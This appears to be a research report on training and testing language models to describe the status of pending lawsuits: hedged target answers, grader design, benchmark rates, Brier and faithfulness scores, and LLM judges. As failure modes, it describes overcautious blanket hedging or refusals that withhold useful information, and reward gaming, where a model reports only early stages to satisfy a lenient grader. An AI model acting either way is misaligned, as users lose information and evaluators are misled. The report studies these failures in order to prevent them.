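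The recipe below combines these results and is not taken from any one study. Suppose a developer has a model with a June 2026 cutoff and trains it to describe lawsuits in October. A v. B stands for one of several thousand training cases.

The developer should choose cases that were open at the cutoff, because the model can't have learned how they ended. Court dockets are a better place to find them than news stories, which favor famous cases. The selection should include criminal and civil cases at every stage.

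Before writing target answers, the developer needs to find out what the model remembers. It could ask the model about each stage of the case several times, in different words and with a date ("As of November 2025, had the judge ruled on B's motion to dismiss?"). If the docket for A v. B shows a scheduling order from February 2026 that no newspaper reported, a target answer that mentioned the order would teach the model to state details it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on new information at first reduced a model's false statements but later increased them. When a question comes without documents, the target answer should therefore stop at November 2025.

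The developer would then ask about each case on several imaginary dates, with and without documents:

| Date of the question | Documents supplied | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | None | "As of November 2025, no court had decided whether B broke the contract. That may have changed." |
| December 2028 | None | "As of November 2025, no court had decided whether B broke the contract. The suit has very probably ended since then." |
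| December 2026 | A docket showing a dismissal in September 2026 | "The case ended in September 2026. The docket doesn't show whether A and B settled." |
| December 2026, about August 2026 | The same docket | "The suit was still pending in August 2026." |

The developer sets the strength of the hedge using the earlier formula for how long cases last. With a median of 12 months remaining, the chance that the suit is still pending is 63 percent in July 2026 and 12 percent in December 2028. For short gaps, the developer can also check the estimate against real outcomes, since about a fifth of the cases open in June would have ended by October. Longer gaps require court statistics. The outcomes should appear only in the documents and in answers based on them, or the model will memorize how the training cases ended instead of learning how to describe cases in general.

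Dockets can supply most of the target answers. Chen and colleagues did something similar with professional documents, working backward from each document to a question it answers and using the document as the answer key. A program could turn a docket entry such as "order denying motion to dismiss" into a procedural stage and a date, and lawyers could check a sample. The developer could then train the model on pairs of answers that differ in one respect, with the better answer marked. For example, "As of November 2025, no court had decided the case" would be marked as better than "The suit is pending". Chen and colleagues found that training on such pairs caused less forgetting than training the model to imitate good answers alone.

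Reinforcement learning would need a grader that accepts any statement that was true on the date given in the statement. If the answer key for December 2026 is "settled", a simple grader would give no points to "As of November 2025, no court had decided the case", even though that is the best answer a model can give from memory. But if every true dated statement earned full marks, the model could learn to report only that the lawsuit was filed ("In March 2025, A sued B"), even when it remembers later stages. The reward should therefore be highest for the latest stage that the model remembers.

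Decided cases must make up a large part of the training mix. Otherwise the model could learn to hedge about everything, even Lucy Letby's convictions. The mix should also include invented lawsuits, for which the right answer is "I don't know of such a lawsuit", and questions with false assumptions, such as how much B had to pay after losing at trial. Chen and colleagues used about a third general text to limit forgetting, but that doesn't establish how many decided cases are enough to prevent over-hedging, so a developer would have to try several proportions.

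### Where the recipe could fail

Wrong labels would do the most damage where the penalties are highest. Suppose the program that reads dockets wrongly marks 5 percent of real convictions as something else. With a 50-point penalty, a model that reported every conviction correctly would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 points, less than it would get by saying nothing. It would learn never to mention a conviction, however well known. A developer that wants a 98 percent threshold therefore needs labels that are wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so people would probably have to check every criminal case.

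Labels for civil cases are less sensitive but harder to get right. A docket may show only a dismissal when the parties settled privately, so the recipe should label unexplained dismissals "ended, reason unknown". The program would also have to check other courts' dockets for appeals before labeling a case finished.

The model might also memorize phrases. If most target answers end with "this may have changed", it could learn to add those words to every answer, including one about a final decision from 1998. Varying the wording would help only a little, because the model could still add one of the variants to every answer. Wang and colleagues note that a model can be perfectly calibrated on average by giving the same confidence every time. If half of all the suits had ended, a model that gave each one a 50 percent chance of having ended would look well calibrated, but its answers wouldn't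 help users work out which suits had ended.

Balancing the training data among answers with strong hedges, weak hedges and no hedges, as Wang and colleagues balanced confidence values, should make this less likely. The simulated reader from Band and colleagues could also help. If the model ended every answer with the same warning, the reader would have little basis for estimating differently for a week-old lawsuit and a ten-year-old one, and the model would receive a lower reward than it could by distinguishing them.

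The hardest failure to fix is probably hedging that doesn't reflect what the model knows. The SimpleQA results suggest that a model can learn to decline more often without learning which obscure facts it has right. When describing a lawsuit, it might write "as of November 2025" because many training answers contained recent dates, even though its latest information about the case was from March. The date would make the error more convincing. Asking the same question several times can expose some of these errors, since an invented date is likely to vary between answers, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

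A developer could instead try to train the model to hedge according to its internal state. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* takes roughly this approach, and its method reached a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of trivia questions used in training. It may not work as well for outdated facts. Hossain and colleagues could barely predict from a model's internal state when it would give an outdated name, perhaps because old and current facts look much alike in that state. The elapsed time and the usual length of similar cases may therefore be a better guide to whether A v. B has ended than any confidence the model reports.

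## How could such answers be tested?

No published benchmark seems to test models on pending lawsuits or investigations. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that only 10 give a date for every item. None grades whether a model used the version of the law that applied at the time. Tests about court cases mostly use decided ones. In *CaseFacts* (2026), for example, a model has to label claims about US Supreme Court rulings as supported, refuted or overruled. Ratings by journalists, like those the EBU collected, can cover current disputes, but repeating them for every new model would take a lot of work.

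*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest general test. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, including some whose answers had changed since the model's training cutoff. On those, the models that usually answered more accurately were worse at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

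AbstentionBench counts any answer with a caveat as an abstention. It would therefore give the same mark to "I can't comment on lawsuits" and "As of November 2025, no court had decided the case, but that may have changed," although only the second gives the user information about the case. A test for lawsuits also has to grade what the answer says about the case.

### The test item

This test combines parts of several studies. Each item has four parts: a case, its stage at the model's cutoff, its stage on the date of the question, and the documents the model receives. For example, A v. B was pending at the cutoff in June 2026 and had settled by the question date, 5 December 2026. The tester should also record the latest stage the model can recall when the question includes a date, because whether the model's doubt is unwarranted depends on the information available to it.

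The tester asks "What is the status of A v. B?" under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| No date | The question alone | "As of November 2025, no court had decided whether B broke the contract. I don't know what has happened since." |
| Date only | The question and today's date | "As of November 2025, no court had decided whether B broke the contract. The suit may well have ended since then." |
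| Live search | The question, the date and a search tool | "A and B settled in September 2026." |
| Outdated article | The question, the date and a news story about the November 2025 ruling | "In November 2025 the judge denied B's motion to dismiss. The suit may well have ended since then." |

Comparing the conditions helps explain errors. If a model hedges when it has only the date but calls the suit pending when it also has the article, it is treating the article as current. If it calls the suit pending after a search, the tester can check the search results to see whether the model overlooked the settlement or never found it. The tester should save those results, because the pages may change before anyone repeats the test. The tester should also put the date in the same place every time, since models in the test on Vietnam's redrawn map responded differently when the date was in the question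 than when it was in the system prompt.

### Decided cases, invented cases and missing answers

If every case in the test was open at the cutoff, a model could get a perfect score by hedging about everything. The test therefore also needs cases that were already decided, such as a conviction that became final ten years ago, where a good answer gives the result without hedging. Some of the open cases should still be pending on the question date, or a model could do well by guessing that every case has ended.

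The test also needs invented cases. The tester makes up two plausible companies, checks that no lawsuit between them exists, and asks the model how the lawsuit ended. Magesh and colleagues similarly asked legal research tools what a fictional judge had contributed to the law, and counted any contribution the tools described as an error. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes attempts, before the open model's release, to make it report a nonexistent lawsuit involving a private person. The model refused in the vast majority of attempts, but results varied widely between languages and names, so a test in English alone could miss problems in other languages.

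A model may also invent an outcome when its documents concern a real but different case. Demir (2026) studied a version of this problem in *Commit or Abstain?*, using the CaseHOLD dataset. In CaseHOLD, a model reads part of a court opinion and chooses from five options what a case cited there had decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the right answer with a similar ruling from another case, so that "none" was correct. Six ordinary language models, mostly inexpensive, picked a wrong ruling in 38 to 86 percent of those items.

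Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a ruling in 30 percent of the items where none of the listed rulings was right. But it answered "none" in 26 percent of the items where the right ruling was listed, while the ordinary models did so in less than 8 percent. Demir reports both rates because a single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off.

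When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed, wrong picks fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all items. But the share of items that a person would have to review even though the right ruling was on the list rose from 3 to 12.7 percent. These models chose from a list with little reasoning, so the rates may not apply to written answers about lawsuits. The method still applies, because a tester could give a model articles about another company's suit against B and ask how A v. B ended.

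### Six rates and 100 items

The test should report a rate for each of the five errors and one for needless hedges, where an answer correctly states the result of a decided case but warns that it may have changed. Each rate is the number of cases in which the fault occurred divided by the number in which it could have occurred.

| Rate | Out of |
|---|---|
| Invented dispute | Invented cases |
| Invented outcome | Cases open at the cutoff |
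| Outdated status | Cases whose stage changed after the cutoff |
| Stage error | All real cases |
| Unwarranted doubt | Decided cases |
| Needless hedge | Decided cases |

Suppose the test has 100 items: 30 cases that were open at the cutoff and have since ended, 20 that are still pending, 30 decided cases and 20 invented ones. Three imaginary models answer from memory:

- The first gives the latest stage it remembers, with its date, and always adds "this may have changed".
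- The second gives the latest stage in the present tense, with no date.
- The third says "the parties settled" whenever it doesn't remember a decision. This is true of 18 of the 30 cases that have ended.

All three models give correct answers about the decided cases. For the invented suits, the first two answer that the suits are unfamiliar, while the third describes settlements.

| | Always hedges | Never updates | Always guesses "settled" |
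|---|---|---|---|
| Invented disputes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Invented outcomes | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Outdated statuses | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Needless hedges | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Answers without an error | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

The model that always hedges invents no outcomes, but it fails on all 30 decided cases. If its answer were instead "I can't tell you how the case stands, because it may have changed", those 30 answers would count as unwarranted doubt. It would still get a perfect score if tested only on the 50 open cases. Its total is the same as that of the model that never updates, although the two have opposite faults.

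If a tester paired each decided case with one that had ended since the cutoff, and gave credit only when a model got both right, the first two imaginary models would score zero. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also uses pairs. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair a model should carry out one task and decline the other. None of the 17 models tested handled more than 60 percent of the pairs correctly.

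Thirty cases are enough to catch a model that always fails, but too few to show that a model rarely fails. A model that makes no errors on 30 cases could still have a true error rate of almost 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show that a model wrongly reports convictions less than 2 percent of the time, a tester would need about 150 criminal cases with no such errors.

### Establishing the right answer

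Someone has to find out where each case stood on the question date. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, wrote useful rules for a similar job. CruxBench tests whether models can come up with questions whose answers would help to forecast a larger event. Another model with access to a news search then determines how each question turned out. For lawsuits, the most useful rules are:

- Count an event only if a source reports it explicitly and gives a reliable date. If sources are missing, unclear or in conflict, mark the question "unresolvable" instead of guessing.
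- Keep related events apart. An arrest is not a formal charge. In a lawsuit, an announced settlement is likewise not yet a dismissal.
- Don't treat a delay as a final "no". If the judge in a case moves the trial from November to March, the question "Will the trial start this year?" stays open until 31 December, because the judge could change the date again.
- Don't use hindsight. An event settles a question early only if people could tell at the time that it had made the other answer impossible.

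Dai and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the model had the right answer for 96.9 percent of the questions, and both the right answer and the right date for 92.6 percent. This accuracy is good enough for a first draft, but people should still check the criminal cases.

Court records can supply much of the evidence. Lera and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed list of questions about each document in a docket, and let it reply that the document didn't contain the answer. A tester could draft labels this way. But to label a case "still pending", someone needs to check an up-to-date docket on the date the question is asked.

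Lawyers may also disagree about a case's stage, such as whether a court has decided a case when a jury has found B liable but hasn't set the damages. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a test about how later decisions treat earlier ones, removed ambiguous examples, which left 329. Where several labels were acceptable, it gave credit for any of them. Removing disputed cases from a test about lawsuits would make it tidier but too easy, since readers are probably most likely to misunderstand those cases. It would be better to accept every defensible label and report the disputed cases separately.

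A warning is sometimes needed even when a case has been decided. For example, Lucy Letby's convictions stood in early December 2026, but an official review was under way.

### The Brier score

If a model gives a probability, or the tester asks for one after the answer, the Brier score measures how far it was from what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the model gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Counting from the June cutoff gave A v. B a 0.71 chance of still being pending in December. The suit had settled, so that estimate scores (0.71 − 0)², or about 0.50. If the suit had still been pending, it would have scored (0.71 − 1)², or about 0.08. The better estimate of 0.47, which counted from the last good report, scores 0.22.

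One case is weak evidence of a model's accuracy, so an average over many cases is more useful. If 47 of 100 similar suits are still pending, a model that gives each suit a 0.71 probability of still being pending has a mean squared error of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a model that gives each a probability of 0.47 (lower is better).

As with calibration, a model can do fairly well here by giving every suit the same probability. In the 100-item test, 20 of the 50 open cases were still pending, so a model could score 0.24 on average by assigning 40 percent to every case. A model that uses each case's age and schedule well should do better.

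In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) review studies of "discrimination", the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Models in these studies typically score 0.70 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that scores 0.71 and gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by declining to answer some questions, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. They conclude that a model should often give an uncertain answer with a hedge that reflects its own uncertainty.

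### Does the hedge match the model's uncertainty?

An early way to check this comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. It has three steps:

1. Another model reads the answer and estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, from 0 to 1. This is the answer's decisiveness.
2. The tester asks the same question 20 more times. The model's confidence is the share of new answers that don't contradict the first one.
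3. The answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence.

Suppose a model generates the answer "The suit is probably pending", and readers take "probably" to mean a 70 percent chance. If 12 of the 20 new answers describe the suit as settled, the model's confidence is 8/20, or 0.4. The difference between 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.3, so the answer's faithfulness is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

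To compare models, the researchers averaged faithfulness evenly across confidence levels. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on this measure. With an ordinary prompt, the 2024 models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. The best score rose to 0.70 when the models were told to express uncertainty.

Later researchers have refined the method. The confidence of reasoning models often stays within a narrow range, which leaves almost no answers in some of the original confidence levels. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore divides the answers into equal-sized groups within the range each model uses. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases the numerical value of each hedge on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

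A model might use "probably" differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models and 11 datasets by calculating a model's average confidence when it used each hedge. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 on other datasets. Every other model also did worse on different datasets, though some only slightly. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a hedge means the same in an answer about a lawsuit as it did in a trivia test.

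This method can also reward an outdated answer. A model that has learned only that A v. B is pending may give that answer all 20 times, so "The suit is pending" would get a perfect faithfulness score three months after the settlement. Adding "but it may well have ended" would improve the answer but could lower its score. The method is better suited to dated claims such as "As of November 2025, no court had decided the case". The tester should check hedges about later events against how long similar cases last.

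### Who should grade the answers?

A grader can also check whether the model had good grounds for each claim. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes judging legal answers by whether a source "warrants" each claim that could affect what the user does. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the user's situation, be current on the relevant date and have the legal status the answer gives it. In one example, a user who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer could say yes and cite a real rule on appeal deadlines, but that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

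Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels on 18 answers that they wrote themselves, three for each of six prompts. The answers contained 42 pairs of claims and sources. The answers that gave a default rule all cited real, relevant sources, but the sources often supported only a narrower claim than the one made. The blanket refusals made no unsupported claims but left out information that the user could have had. The pilot shows that the labels can distinguish these problems, but not how often they occur in models' answers, because no model wrote the answers tested and the prompts were designed to be difficult.

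This approach suits the live-search condition well. A news story from November doesn't warrant "The suit is pending" in December. If the docket shows only a dismissal, "A and B settled" isn't warranted either, even if it's true. A grader who checked only the outcome would miss that the claim was unsupported. But checking sources takes time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours of expert work for 250 prompts, although checking a lawsuit's status may be quicker than checking legal advice.

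Using a language model as the judge would save time. The judge in AbstentionBench, a small Llama model, recognized abstentions with 88 percent accuracy. Recognizing outdated information may be harder, especially when the judge has an incomplete record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with 48 technical documents about the internet, each replaced by a newer one. Four models judged answers that cited the old documents as current. The models were given the titles, dates and summaries of both versions, and in some tests also a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

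With a correct record, each judge caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | From the two documents alone | With the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
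| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, let the first three judges catch most of what the record had made them miss. It also brought back most of the false alarms they had raised without the record. The study covers only one kind of document, but a case database that still listed A v. B as pending could plausibly mislead a judge in the same way.

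It would be safer to have a language model extract the stage and date from each answer and a simple program compare them with the answer key. If a language model does the grading, the tester should check it with two of the study's controls. The first is the same answer on an earlier date, when it was correct. For example, "The suit is pending" is wrong in December but was right in August. A grader that objects to every old source would fail this control. The second is a case with a newer document that doesn't change its stage, such as a scheduling order. This would catch a grader that objects whenever a newer document exists. Shah and colleagues also counted an error as caught only when the grader gave the right reason, and a test for lawsuits should do the same.

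### Old test items and small courts

Test items also go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that, after two years, 2.3 percent of the citations in the main part of their earlier benchmark on Thai law no longer matched the current text. Lawsuits change much faster. If the median time remaining is 12 months, three-quarters of the cases that a tester labels "pending" today will have ended within two years.

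If the question includes a date, as in "Where did A v. B stand on 5 December 2026?", the right answer won't change. Taranukhin and Shwartz also recommend keeping the version of each source that was available on the item's date. But a model trained in 2027 may have read about the settlement, in which case A v. B would belong among its decided cases. Each new model therefore needs new open cases. To compare models fairly, the tester should question each one the same number of months after its training cutoff. Keeping some items private, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues do with 500 of theirs, makes developers less likely to train on the answers.

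Testers may struggle to find the correct answer for disputes in small courts. Dai and colleagues examined 50 questions that their model couldn't resolve. In half of them, the necessary data was unavailable or not detailed enough. In another 32 percent, the event was hard to observe, for example because confirming a "no" would have required an exhaustive search. A county court that doesn't put its records online could cause both problems. If testers dropped such cases, the test would mostly cover well-known disputes and would probably understate the error rate for ordinary ones.

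Testers could choose cases from court lists before looking for news coverage, and ask court clerks for missing records. A case is useful even if nobody can establish its current status, because an older record is enough to check a statement such as "As of November 2025, no court had decided the case" and to catch a model that confuses a complaint with a ruling.

Invented cases may also help predict how a model handles real cases from small courts. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a model's responses to concepts that don't exist reliably predict its responses to rare real ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether this is true of lawsuits. If it is, a model that makes up a history for an invented suit is also likely to make one up for a real suit that no newspaper covered.
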